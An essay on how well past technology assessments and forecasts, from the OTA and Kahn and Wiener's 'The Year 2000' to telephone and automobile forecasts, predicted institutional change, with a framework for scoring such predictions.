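# How well past technology assessments foresaw changes in institutions, and what that means for AI risk registers and scenarios

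## What technology assessment is and how its foresight can be scored

Technology assessment is the systematic study of the effects that a technology may have on society. Legislatures and government agencies commission most such studies to help them decide whether to fund, regulate or leave alone a technology before its consequences are known. The term came into use in the United States in the 1960s, but official bodies and expert panels were writing such studies well before then. Many are now old enough to check. A retrospective technology assessment collects past predictions about a technology and compares them with what happened. It needs a fixed definition of an effect and a rule for deciding when a prediction came true.

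### The definition, and the difference from forecasting

The lasting definition of technology assessment comes from Joseph Coates, who led the US National Science Foundation's technology assessment programme in the 1970s. In 1976 he defined it as a class of policy studies that "systematically examine the effects on society" of introducing, extending or modifying a technology, with emphasis on consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed" (quoted in *Technology Assessment*, a short history by the International Association for Impact Assessment, IAIA). Porter, in a 1995 survey of the field also titled *Technology Assessment*, interprets those three adjectives as distinguishing technology assessment from economics, because they describe effects that economic analyses traditionally leave aside.

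A technological forecast predicts whether a device will work, when it will reach the market and how many people will buy it, and an assessment starts from those predictions. Dale Compton, Ford's vice president for research, told congressional hearings in 1976 that the assessment process "tends to assume an existing technology" and then explores what follows from using it (recorded in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment in Business and Government*, 1977). Whirlpool's trash compactor, launched in the 1970s, illustrates this difference. According to IAIA, the company withdrew it because public worry about waste disposal led to hostile press coverage and local bans, not because of a problem with the machine.

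Forecasting is an input to a technology assessment. In Porter's ten steps, the assessors bound the problem, then describe and forecast both the technology and the surrounding society. They then identify, analyse and evaluate the impacts, examine the available policies and communicate the results.

Forecasting how society will change is the step that matters most for institutions, but an early plan for American technology assessment largely left it out. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who introduced the first bill for a technology assessment body, described his proposed method in a 1967 statement, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). He expected technology to change legal and political processes. But he thought changes in values and motivations were slow and hard to predict, so assessors would hold these fixed and use "present human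 values and political motivations" as the frame of reference.

### A short institutional history

In 1969 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences reported to the House science committee on how the country might assess technology. The panel's appendix on method, *Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*, warns that innovations generate "spiraling chains of derivative consequences", which mix with consequences from quite different sources. The panel doubted that long-range assessments of social impact would be convincing, because people understood so little about social systems. It thought it might be possible to assess medium-range effects in many areas.

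Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, told a House hearing in 1970 that technology assessment was "conceptually impossible", because human societies are too interrelated for anyone to trace a technology's effects, even in the past. He preferred to let markets guide technology. Business critics feared that TA would come to mean "technology arrestment".

From 1971 to 1977 the National Science Foundation funded 43 technology assessments and 23 studies of methods and practice. In October 1972 Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide early indications of the good and bad effects of technology. Congress acted partly because it distrusted the executive branch, which had most of the government's experts and used them to argue for its own programmes.

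Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). *The OTA Legacy*, the archive the office left behind, describes how it worked. Committee chairs requested most of the studies, and a major assessment took one to two years. For each one, staff convened a panel of experts and interested parties but did not seek consensus among them. The reports laid out options for Congress without recommending any. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, including studies of electronic mail and of computer networks.

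The office's critics complained most often that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote that too many reports arrived well after Congress had decided. Some Republicans also saw bias. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality control but accused one of its divisions of setting out to discredit President Reagan's missile defence plan. Representative Rush Holt later answered that the office had simply found the technology would not work as claimed. The decisive complaint was duplication. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the 1995 spending bill, argued that other agencies could do the same work, and Congress cut off the money. The office closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it. The House voted in 2019 to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out.

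In a 2010 report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Richard Sclove found the OTA inconsistent in identifying social and ethical implications. He also thought it failed to identify effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, and said too little about cases where one technology sets off a cascade of others. If he was right, we would expect the OTA to have foreseen changes in institutions less well than changes in machines, because institutions tend to change through such interactions and cascades.

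European parliaments began to adopt technology assessment in the 1980s, while the OTA was still operating, and France's parliament set up an assessment office in 1983. According to IAIA, the practice became firmly established in Europe in the early 1990s. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network now links the national offices. Several of them use participatory assessment, in which lay citizens study a technology and give a considered judgement on it, whereas the OTA relied on experts and organised interests.

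In Washington, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, took over the work. It began in 2002 with a trial assessment of biometric technology for border control and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team had published 32 assessments by February 2025 and expected its staff to reach 175 that year, up from 49 at the start. GAO's assessments offer policy options, but some observers have questioned whether an agency built around audits can cover the social side of technology as the OTA tried to.

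### Orders of effect and cultural lag

Assessors count how far an effect lies from the technology in "orders". A first-order effect is the direct use of the thing, a second-order effect follows from that use, and so on outward. Coates illustrated the idea in 1971 with a chain that begins at the television set, which Porter reproduces in full:

1. People have a new source of entertainment in their homes.
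2. They stay in more, and go less often to the clubs and bars where they used to meet.
3. Residents of a community therefore know each other less well.
4. As strangers, they find it hard to unite against common problems, and they feel isolated.
5. Members of a family come to depend on each other for most of their psychological needs.
6. Husbands and wives cannot meet such heavy demands, and some of them divorce.

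Porter calls the exercise "semi-serious" and notes that Coates's companion pieces on the automobile and the refrigerator also end in divorce at the sixth order. A chain that ends the same way for three household goods is weak evidence about the effects of any one of them. The whole chain can be improbable even when each link is plausible. If each of the five steps after the first has an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the chain reaches divorce about 17 per cent of the time. The Academy's panel saw another problem with such chains, because real effects have many causes at once. Social life in a town might decline because of television, longer commutes and a closed factory together, and a chain that starts from television alone would miss the other two.

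Most changes to institutions are second-order or higher-order effects of a technology, and they often come late. The American sociologist William Ogburn named this pattern "cultural lag" in 1922. He argued that tools and machines tend to change first, and that laws, customs and organisations adapt to them later, sometimes after decades of strain. In one of his examples, factory machines injured large numbers of American workers for a generation or more before the states passed laws to compensate them, mostly in the 1910s.

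Because of cultural lag, forecasters have reason to set later dates for institutional changes than for new devices, and to wait before calling a prediction wrong. But cultural lag describes only how technology affects institutions, and institutions can also steer a technology or keep it out. The National Academies panel pointed out that public decisions, such as licensing television stations and allocating frequencies, strongly shaped the technology itself. It also blamed interests vested in older ways of working for the slow arrival of low-cost housing and better traffic control.

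### Institutions and the five scores

An institution here means an organisation or settled set of rules through which a society does something, such as the post, the courts, schools, political parties or the press. An institutional shift is a lasting change in an institution's rules, role, funding, size or existence. For example, a court shifts when it stops accepting paper filings, because its rules have changed for everyone who uses it, but not when it buys word processors.

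The official definitions of technology assessment did not always explicitly mention institutions. Researchers at George Washington University listed "institutional" systems among the things a technology affects, while the OTA's working definition covered society, the environment and the economy.

Five scores cover the possible results of comparing a prediction about an institution with the historical record. Suppose a 1950 study of an imaginary country predicts that home blood-testing machines will lead the health service to close its district laboratories by 1970.

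| Score | What happens in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Foreseen | Patients test themselves at home, and the service closes the laboratories between 1966 and 1971. |
| Right function but wrong technology | The laboratories close on time, but because couriers now take samples to one automated plant. |
| Wrong timing | Home machines do close the laboratories, in 1995. |
| Wrong direction | Anxious home users ask for second tests, and the service opens more laboratories. |
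| Missed | Insurers start to set premiums by home results, and parliament creates a regulator to stop them. The study never mentions insurers. |

If a predicted shift has not happened and its date has not passed, it cannot be scored yet. If the date has passed and the shift still has not happened, "wrong timing" fits when the shift is visibly under way, and "wrong direction" fits when the institution has stayed as it was or moved the other way. "Missed" should apply only to shifts within the study's own scope, since no study can mention everything.

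The second score is also open to Ruff's objection. Saying that couriers, rather than home machines, closed the laboratories is a causal claim, and such claims are hard to settle even decades later. It is much easier to establish whether the laboratories closed at all, so a dispute over cause can move a prediction between the first two scores without casting doubt on whether the shift happened.

The scores can be used to calculate both the share of predictions that came true and the share of actual institutional shifts that were predicted. Suppose a study makes 20 predictions about institutions, 10 of them come true, and the technology leads to 40 shifts in all. Half the study's predictions were right, and it foresaw a quarter of the shifts. Cautious authors can score well on the first measure by predicting little. The second requires someone to list the shifts afterwards.

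### Four difficulties in scoring

A prediction can be worded so vaguely that it cannot turn out to be wrong. The summary of GAO's *On the Horizon* (2026), a report on emerging technologies, states that general-purpose robots "could alter daily life". No future that includes such robots would contradict it. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because assessment serves as an early warning. IAIA holds that the goal of assessment has never been to predict exact effects and their timing. A long list of things that "may" happen will also contain some that do, simply because it is long. It is safest to score a statement only if it names an institution and a change, and to record how firmly the author worded it.

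Hindsight biases scoring. A scorer who knows what happened will read the outcome into phrases that meant something else to their author, for example by treating a 1970s passage about "information utilities" as a description of the web. Misses will also look careless, because the changes now seem obvious. Writing down what a passage predicts before looking up the outcome helps only a little, because scorers already know about major changes such as the internet.

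Famous predictions are a poor sample because people repeat the absurd failures and uncanny successes and forget the ordinary forecasts. Scoring every relevant statement in a document avoids this problem, and official studies are well suited to it. The OTA's archive, for example, holds all its formal reports, which come to more than 100,000 pages with the background papers included. The choice of subjects still skews the sample, however. A survey for the National Science Foundation, which the lawyer Ronald May described in 1975, found about ten assessments prompted by an existing problem for every one prompted by a new technology. Assessors were often studying technologies whose problems had already begun to show, which should have made their job easier.

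The last difficulty is that a good warning may prevent what it predicts. In 1976 the OTA warned of the effects of offshore energy projects, including a plan to float nuclear power stations at sea. No American utility went on to operate one. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than the utilities had expected, which may be enough to explain this, and we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the warning contributed. *Evaluation designs for technology assessments and forecasts* (1977) distinguishes validity (whether a study was right) from utility (whether it was useful). A warning may score poorly on validity because officials heeded it. A scorer can look for evidence that they did, such as a law, a hearing or a cancelled order that cites the study. Without such evidence, the scorer has to judge the prediction by the outcome.

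## Studies that scored many old forecasts at once

Several researchers have collected and scored large numbers of old forecasts. They used different rules for deciding whether a forecast had come true, and most of them focused on machines. George Wise also compared forecasts of technology with forecasts of its effects on society. Those effects include changes in institutions, so his comparison is a good place to start.

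### Machines and their effects

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made over those fifty years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

Part of that gap may come from the same arithmetic that weakens Coates's television chain, because an effect can follow only if the machine arrives first. Effects are also harder to judge. Anyone can check whether television exists, but two careful scorers may disagree about whether it weakened family life. Wise's result is still a good reason to trust forecasters less on society than on machinery, but it doesn't prove that they understood society less well.

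He also found that predictions of no change were as accurate as predictions of change. On this evidence, people who doubt a bold forecast are no more accurate when they assume, as they often do, that things will stay as they are.

Social forecasts about the economy or population are easier to check than those about the role of the courts or the press, because governments publish economic and population figures but rarely measure changes in institutions' roles. Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy, covered only technology in an earlier study, but included economics and demographics when it set out to verify at least 400 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead.

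Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, saw a gap like the one Wise found when she reread *Toward the Year 2018*, a volume the Foreign Policy Association published in 1968. She concluded in the *New Yorker* that inventors had produced most of the machines it predicted, but that most of those machines had had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968" (discussed in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*). Her conclusion is weaker evidence than Wise's comparison because it is one reader's judgement of fourteen contributors, made without a scoring rule.

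Some of the technology forecasts were also wrong. WSHU's *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago* (2018), a radio interview with Lepore, begins by counting pocket computers and long-distance video calls as correct predictions and control of the climate as an incorrect one. Charles Scarlott of Stanford expected breeder reactors to lead American energy production and natural gas to fade, a forecast that Bunk's *The 1968 Book That Tried to Predict the World of 2018* calls exactly incorrect. The gloomiest contributor, the demographer Philip Hauser, expected the gap between rich and poor to widen within and between countries, according to Using Data's *Towards the year 2018*.

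The contributors who forecast computers most accurately said the least about computers' effects. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs expected people to send pictures and text, and to operate distant computers, on a scale approaching that of the telephone, but wrote that he could not guess what this would do to the world. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected computers to hold tax, school, hospital and bank records and to exchange them over a vast network. He expected that a researcher at a desk could then combine a stranger's shopping records with the stranger's school results. Pool asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do this, but declined to answer.

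He had identified an institution, privacy law, that did come under strain. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, the year in the book's title. But he had only asked a question, which can't be scored as a forecast. Lepore thought this reluctance to give answers was the failing of the whole volume, because people built the machines assuming that someone would have found the answers by 2018. Pierce's modesty is easier to defend in light of Wise's findings, but it left readers with no account of the consequences to argue with.

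### What forecasters expected of the telephone

Pool later studied how earlier forecasters had handled the same problem. MIT seminars for the telephone's centenary in 1976 led to an anthology, *The Social Impact of the Telephone* (1977), and in 1983 he published a longer study of forecasts made about the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War. He asked which forecasts were right, which were wrong and why.

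Some writers wrongly expected the telephone to defeat crime, which would have transformed the work of the police and the courts. Pool noticed that these forecasts came from journalists and reformers, not from the developers of the telephone system or experts in law enforcement.

Alexander Graham Bell did much better in 1878, when he wrote from London to advise the organisers of a new telephone company. He described wires running from houses, shops and factories to a central office, where the company could connect any two of them. He was forecasting an organisation as well as a device, and telephone exchanges became a new kind of institution with the basic arrangement he had described.

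Book and Frontani (2002) report in *Forecasting the Internet* that Pool credited the best forecasters' success to considering the technology and its market together. He found little market analysis in the record as a whole. Forecasters seldom worked out who would pay for the telephone. Most wrote about when it would be available, how people might use it, its side effects, how it would interact with other technologies and whether it could serve social goals.

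Elisha Gray and William Orton both judged the market for the telephone by the one that already existed. Gray understood the technology and came within hours of beating Bell to the patent office, yet in 1875 he wrote to his attorney that the talking telegraph had no commercial value at present. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) includes the letter alongside the better-known case of Orton, the president of Western Union, who turned down Bell's patents for $100,000 in late 1876. His company carried nearly 20 million telegrams that year, more than four times as many as a decade earlier, so he had little reason to think its position was in danger.

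Others misjudged the market for the telephone, imagining it as a way to broadcast from one source to many listeners. Bell's own demonstrations encouraged this. He recited Hamlet's soliloquy over the wire at the Philadelphia centennial exhibition in 1876, and an audience in New York later listened to an organist playing "Yankee Doodle" in Boston. The novelist Edward Bellamy pictured people in slippers and dressing gowns choosing among the entertainments of every city on Earth.

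Theodore Puskas opened a telephone newspaper in Budapest in 1893, and it gained more than six thousand subscribers. The daily programme included news, stock prices, reports from parliament and sport, with theatre, concerts and lectures in the evening. Some subscribers could attach a phonograph to the receiver and record the news to hear later. Radio then did the same job without wires, and the telephone version faded.

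Of the five scores, this case clearly fits "right function but wrong technology". Bellamy and Puskas anticipated the institution of the broadcaster, with a daily schedule and a mass audience at home, a generation before radio made it common. A scorer who asked only whether people would use telephones this way would record a failure.

Pool's study has its own weaknesses. He complained that historians and social scientists had produced very few significant forecasts or analyses of the telephone's social effects, so he had little careful work to test. He also observed that visionary writing about the telephone stopped once it had reached a significant number of homes, so his sample comes mostly from the years when people knew least. And he thought it was almost as hard to say what the telephone had done to society as to forecast it. This is close to Ruff's objection, and it limits any explanation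 of *why* a forecast came true. Book and Frontani still found his method useful enough to apply to 244 press predictions about the internet.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and it turned to long-range forecasting. In 1967 he and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred innovations they thought very likely by that date. The list also appeared that summer in *Toward the Year 2000*, a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Academy had set up a commission on the year 2000 and had asked Kahn for a baseline to work from.

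Kahn and Wiener thought most readers would accept the first twenty-five items on the list as progress, and the next twenty-five were openly controversial. They included the last fifty because they were interesting and to show that a list this long is fairly easy to produce.

Thirty-five years later Richard Albright tested it. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the method in detail. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Albright recruited eight experts from a range of scientific fields, some industrial and some academic, who worked independently. Each gave every item a mark from 1 to 5:

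1. a truly remarkable prediction that came true;
2. a good prediction that came true;
3. a prediction that might still come true but hadn't yet;
4. a prediction that was simply wrong;
5. a prediction so strange that the judge wondered what its authors had been thinking.

About 45 per cent of the items had an average mark of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The panel gave its best marks to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasting to homes and the many applications of lasers. Human hibernation for days or months, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence were near the bottom.

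The averaging rule can give odd results. If four judges mark an item 1 and the other four mark it 3, the average is 2 and the item passes, though half the panel think it hasn't happened. If seven judges mark an item 2 and one marks it 3, the average is 2.125 and the item fails. Muehlhauser points out that averaging ranked categories is technically improper, but he doubts that a better statistic would change the overall results much.

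Vague wording was a bigger problem. The judges agreed about satellite broadcasting, which has one plain meaning, but disagreed about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Whether the sixty-seventh item, oil from shale, counts as correct depends on both its wording and the date of judgment. American companies had made little progress with it by 2002. A decade later they were producing millions of barrels a day from shale formations, but by fracturing the rock rather than mining and heating it, as people in 1967 had mostly imagined.

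The score also weights all items equally, so widespread use of robots counts the same as improved fluid amplifiers. Fred Iklé warned in the same special issue against judging forecasts only by whether they came true, because trivial or useless predictions that come true are easy to make.

Very few of the hundred items concern institutions. The closest is probably number 91, "flexible penology without necessarily using prisons", by means of surveillance and monitoring. American courts began using electronic tags in the 1980s, so the technology arrived in time, but the number of Americans in prison grew several times over between 1967 and 2000. A judge who asked only about the technique could fairly mark the item correct, but if we read it as a forecast that prisons would matter less, it went in the wrong direction.

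### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright sorted the hundred items into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but in every other field the figure was about half or lower. The Bell Labs abstract of his paper lists the other fields as infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

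Albright's explanation was that computing and communication had long-running trends of rising capability and falling cost, already visible in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment, and their experiments produced further improvements that sustained the trend. A forecaster could extend the curve and then ask what people would do when computing was very cheap. Albright recommended looking for similar trends when forecasting today.

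The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one field in one list, and Albright worked it out after seeing the result. It also helps little with institutional change, because forecasters cannot predict the closure of a post office or the passing of a privacy law by extrapolating falling costs. Cheaper computing makes some institutional changes possible, but legislators, managers and voters decide which to make.

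Even simple projections can mislead. Roger Revelle reminded the Academy's commission that American planners in 1935 had projected a population of 165 million by 1990. The country had about 190 million people by 1965. The planners had said their figure assumed the low birth rates of the 1930s would continue, but their readers had ignored that condition.

### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

In the book, Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each of the hundred items was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. About 45 per cent of the items were judged accurate, so Kahn and Wiener look extremely overconfident. By comparison, in the studies Muehlhauser cites, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer to a general knowledge question are right 70 to 80 per cent of the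 time.

On a more charitable reading, the forecasters may have agreed only that each item had a "great likelihood", meaning between 65 and 90 per cent. Muehlhauser considers this and still finds them overconfident, though less grossly. Even at 65 per cent, about 65 of the hundred items should have come true, 20 more than did.

He prefers the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If the first hundred were all more likely than anything on the second list, each must have had a chance above 83 per cent. This assumes that the two lists don't overlap at all in probability, which such a loose phrase may not justify. But Kahn and Wiener also wrote in their Daedalus article that innovation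 in the hundred areas would "almost certainly occur", which supports his reading.

The forecasters' best defence may be that they predicted innovation only in "areas". That is a weaker claim than predicting a working product in wide use, and some of the judges may have held them to the stronger one. Muehlhauser stresses that the 45 per cent figure doesn't measure their skill. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same items, so we can't tell whether 45 per cent was good or poor for the time.

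As a broader defence, the book calls itself a framework for speculation and denies that it is an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this denial to cover the scenarios that fill most of the book. The list, with its estimates and talk of bets, seems to him to be a set of predictions, which is the more natural reading.

### What the surprise-free projections were for

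Kahn and Wiener built their scenarios by identifying thirteen long-running trends in Western society, among them secularisation, urbanisation, rising affluence and the growth of science. They extended these trends to 2000, leaving out wars, revolutions, depressions and other shocks, and called the result a "surprise-free" projection. They then developed a more detailed version, the "Standard World", and eight "canonical variations" on it. In some variations nations cooperated more closely, in others they turned inward, and in the rest they fell into greater disorder.

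They offered the surprise-free projection as a norm that readers could use for comparison, argue with and vary, and didn't claim that it was likely. Among a thousand possible futures, they wrote, it might have a probability well below one in a hundred and still be more probable than any of the others. In a related essay, Kahn wrote that the whole approach aimed to stretch the imagination, clarify issues and help people recognise new patterns and crises.

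These are reasonable aims, but a percentage of correct forecasts can't measure whether he achieved them. Iklé's essay gives part of the reason. A prediction meant to guide a decision compares several courses of action, and we can check only what it said about the one taken. For example, a man who buys a Ford never learns how he would have fared with a Chrysler.

The authors forecast population much better than they forecast changes to states. They expected 6.4 billion people in 2000, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and were close for both China and India. But in all nine of their worlds they assumed few and minor frontier changes among the older nations. Their table of incomes for 2000 includes the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, none of which still existed by then. Two of the nine worlds feature an "eroded Communist movement", so they had imagined the ideology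 weakening, but not the Soviet state disappearing.

Their forecast for the business firm also did poorly. They expected the affluent countries to become "postindustrial" societies, in which firms would no longer be the major source of innovation and universities and other intellectual institutions would take a central place. Companies paid for roughly a third of American research and development in the mid-1960s and about two-thirds by 2000. Research spending is only a rough measure of innovation, but it shifted in the opposite direction from their forecast.

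Kahn's view of how society changes may explain some of this. In the related essay, which Muehlhauser quotes, he sorted the factors a forecaster must consider by how predictable they are. He put a nation's "character, institutions and style" in the most stable group, with climate and topography, and placed technology among things that change slowly. Daddario had similarly held values and political motives fixed in his plan for technology assessment.

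Their own reading of history should have made them doubt it. They thought a surprise-free projection made in 1900 would have included a Western-dominated world that widely accepted parliamentary government as the ideal. Within thirty-three years, a world war had devastated Europe, five major dynasties had fallen, and Communists and Fascists had taken power. They thought probably nobody would have predicted most of these events. Yet they were willing to bet small sums, at even odds, that the next third of a century would bring fewer big surprises than either of the previous two.

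### Who made the better forecasts

Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to forecast accuracy, and that expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Book and Frontani describe a test, reported by the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, in which secondary-school pupils were as likely as industry experts and academics to predict correctly whether a technology would succeed.

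The software engineer Dan Luu came to a different conclusion after scoring individual futurists, all of whom had poor records. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them himself, and checked predictions old enough to judge. He put accuracy at 7 per cent for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, 3 per cent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent for Patrick Dixon. He couldn't give a percentage to John Naisbitt or Alvin Toffler because most of their predictions were too vague. When Toffler was specific, Luu thought, he tended to declare a trend important just before it stopped.

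Kurzweil's accuracy figure depends heavily on the scorer. Admirers credit him with 86 per cent, but Luu got 7 per cent from the list of predictions they cite. The admirers counted predictions as essentially correct if they were a year or two late. Paul Crabtree's 2007 review of H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* was also generous, finding about 80 per cent of the predictions at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*. These percentages mean little unless we know how much credit each scorer gave for partial success.

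Luu thought these writers had poor records because they applied a few big ideas to every subject and didn't study their past errors. Kurzweil, for example, relied on accelerating growth. In 2001 he wrote that human lifespans were lengthening by almost half a year every year, and would be lengthening by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu put the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Albright's advice to follow sustained trends would have worked well for Kurzweil in computing, but he applied the same curve to medicine without evidence that it held there.

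For comparison, Luu chose people he remembered as having good records, which he admits could bias the results. Steve Yegge, an engineer at Amazon and Google, scored 50 per cent. Bill Gates and Microsoft's early leaders gave dates too vague to score, but Luu judged their general picture uncannily accurate. He credits their deep knowledge of their own field and the information that flowed through their companies, though Gates could also use Microsoft to help bring about the future he described. Wise's evidence conflicts with Luu's explanation and deserves more weight because his sample was not chosen for success.

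The economist Bryan Caplan was right every time. He mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people he thought were badly wrong.

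## The automobile: forecasts from 1901 to 1979

Studies that score a hundred forecasts can't look closely at each one. The automobile allows a closer look because people assessed it repeatedly over nearly eighty years. The novelist H. G. Wells wrote about it in 1901, when motor cars were still experimental. A British royal commission examined it in 1905 and 1906, an American presidential committee covered it in 1933, and the OTA reported on it in 1979. Comparing the four shows which institutional changes somebody expected and which people noticed only after they had begun.

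### What the word "automobile" includes

The 1969 National Academies panel thought of a technology as a system of technical and social innovations. It used "the automobile" to mean the factories, dealers and service stations, the highway programme, and the staff and equipment that control city traffic. The term also covered liability insurance and the relevant parts of tort law, which decides who must compensate an injured person.

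Most of the items on that list are institutions, and how harshly we should score a forecaster who missed them depends on how much the car needed them. Missing insurance is easy to excuse if it is a remote consequence of the car, but if cars can't run in large numbers without some way to pay for injuries, a forecast that describes only vehicles leaves out much of the subject.

The panel also distinguished arrangements that help a technology spread from those that restrain its users or make them pay for harm. Road funds and dealers' credit belong to the first group, and driving licences and compulsory insurance to the second.

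In the panel's view, assessors tend to notice the car's effects late because its spread depends on small decisions by many buyers. Governments can examine power reactors at the outset because they are built in a few large projects, usually with public money behind the early ones. Public decisions still shaped the car, as they shaped television, because governments chose where to build highways.

### Wells on roads and cities, 1901

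Wells published his forecast of the twentieth century as magazine articles and then as a book, *Anticipations* (second edition 1902). He began with transport because he thought it developed fairly independently of politics and that much else depended on it.

His main argument was that transport always determines how a country's population is spread. Few people will travel more than an hour each way to work, so the distance they can cover in an hour limits the size of a city. Walkers can live up to four miles from the centre, and people with horses six to eight. Suburban railways had extended the limit to ten or twelve miles. At thirty miles an hour the radius would be thirty miles, and the city could cover more than 2,800 square miles.

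Wells admitted that he had once forecast city growth by extending the trend. London's population had multiplied by seven in a century, so he had imagined it multiplying again, with everyone living in giant tenements. He replaced this method with "an analysis of operating causes". Albright found that forecasters of computing did well by following long-running trends, but the trend was misleading for cities, because railways had drawn trade and people into the centre and faster daily journeys would let them move out again.

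Wells forecast from this argument that a Londoner of 2000 might choose a home almost anywhere in England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. Doctors, schools and shops would gather in secondary centres such as Guildford, and different types of people would settle in different suburbs. So many homes would spread across the country that the words "town" and "city" would become obsolete. He called the result an "urban region".

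The movement he described took place on both sides of the Atlantic. According to the historian Joseph Irrante's *The Road to Autopia*, outlying districts in the United States grew twice as fast as their cities during the 1920s. By 1940, 13 million Americans lived in communities that public transport did not reach. Branch banks, department stores and dentists followed their customers out of the cities. The National Academies' *Twentieth Century Metropolitanization* treats the rise of metropolitan communities as the main feature of the century's urban growth.

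Wells's population figures are harder to score because the result depends on where London's boundary is drawn. He thought it safe to assume that London would go well over twenty million, by which he meant a city diffused over a huge area. His forecast was far too high for Greater London, which had about 7.2 million people in the 2001 census, but nearly right for London, the South East and the East of England combined, which had about 20.6 million.

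He was less successful at naming the organisations that would carry out these changes. He expected motor omnibus companies to win the legal power to build private roads for fast traffic, after "tough legislative struggles". He thought construction might begin within the decade, and imagined English readers of 1910 learning that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of these roads. The roads would have asphalt surfaces, separate carriageways for each direction and bridges instead of level crossings. This is a good description of a motorway, but Britain did not open its first until 1958.

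A few private motor roads appeared, such as the toll parkway that William Vanderbilt opened on Long Island in 1908, but governments generally took over the job. Britain's next major transport inquiry said in 1931 that it was "strongly opposed" to private toll roads for motors, Commercial Motor reported at the time. In the United States, the federal government had long paid about half the cost of the main road network and later paid about two-thirds. It paid 90 per cent for the new Interstate highways, according to *The Auto in America's Landscape and Way of Life*, an article written while they were under construction.

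Wells also expected that within fifty years the Post Office would deliver nearly everything a household needed, from newspapers to parcels at a penny a pound. He thought department stores, which flourished because public delivery was so poor, might then give way to specialised shops. In America, according to Irrante, department stores instead opened suburban branches, and mail-order firms such as Sears, Roebuck became chains of shops, because customers could now drive to them.

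### Britain's Royal Commission, 1906

The British government appointed the Royal Commission on Motor Cars in September 1905, under Viscount Selby, and received its report the following July. The commission's seven members included the head of London's police, Edward Henry. They held forty sittings and heard 120 witnesses (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 1906). The commission cost £2,455 (British History Online, *List of commissions and officials*, 1995).

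Their royal warrant, printed in The Gazette, asked them to study the existing Motor Car Acts, foreign law, damage to roads, and whether to charge motorists more and how to spend the money. Complaints about dust, speed and broken roads had already shown them where the law was failing, so they didn't have to imagine a future society. Opposition was milder in the United States, where a 1903 trade journal, quoted by the historian James Flink in *Car Culture*, reported that "fanatical opposition" to the automobile was very rare.

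The commissioners could also see how quickly the problem was growing. *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars*, a newspaper account from October 1906, gives their figures of 51,000 cars in Britain in January 1905 and 88,600 by May 1906, an increase of almost three-quarters. The commissioners recommended that a central department collect the taxes on cars and share them among the local authorities that maintained the roads.

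One case shows why the authorities wanted help. *Royal conclusions*, Patric Cunnane's history of British transport law, retells evidence from a county councils' witness about a carrier whose heavy vehicles had narrow iron tyres. The vehicles made 22 journeys a day over six miles of road between Blackburn and Preston and did £9,000 of damage in three months. The council couldn't recover the money, so the county's ratepayers paid for damage done in earning the carrier's profit. A tax on vehicles was an obvious remedy.

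The government did nothing about this at first. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, raised the duties on cars and added a tax of threepence a gallon on petrol. He explained in his budget speech (Hansard, 1909) that motorists would pay more petrol tax the farther they drove and the more powerful their cars were. He expected to raise about £600,000 for roads in the first year, to be kept in a separate account.

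The new Road Board and its Road Fund closely resembled what the commission had proposed. They paid for better surfaces but did little to create a national network, according to the RAC Foundation's *What Went Wrong?* (2017). Parliament did not establish a system of trunk roads under the Ministry of Transport until 1936. The commission had proposed a central fund but left the roads in local hands.

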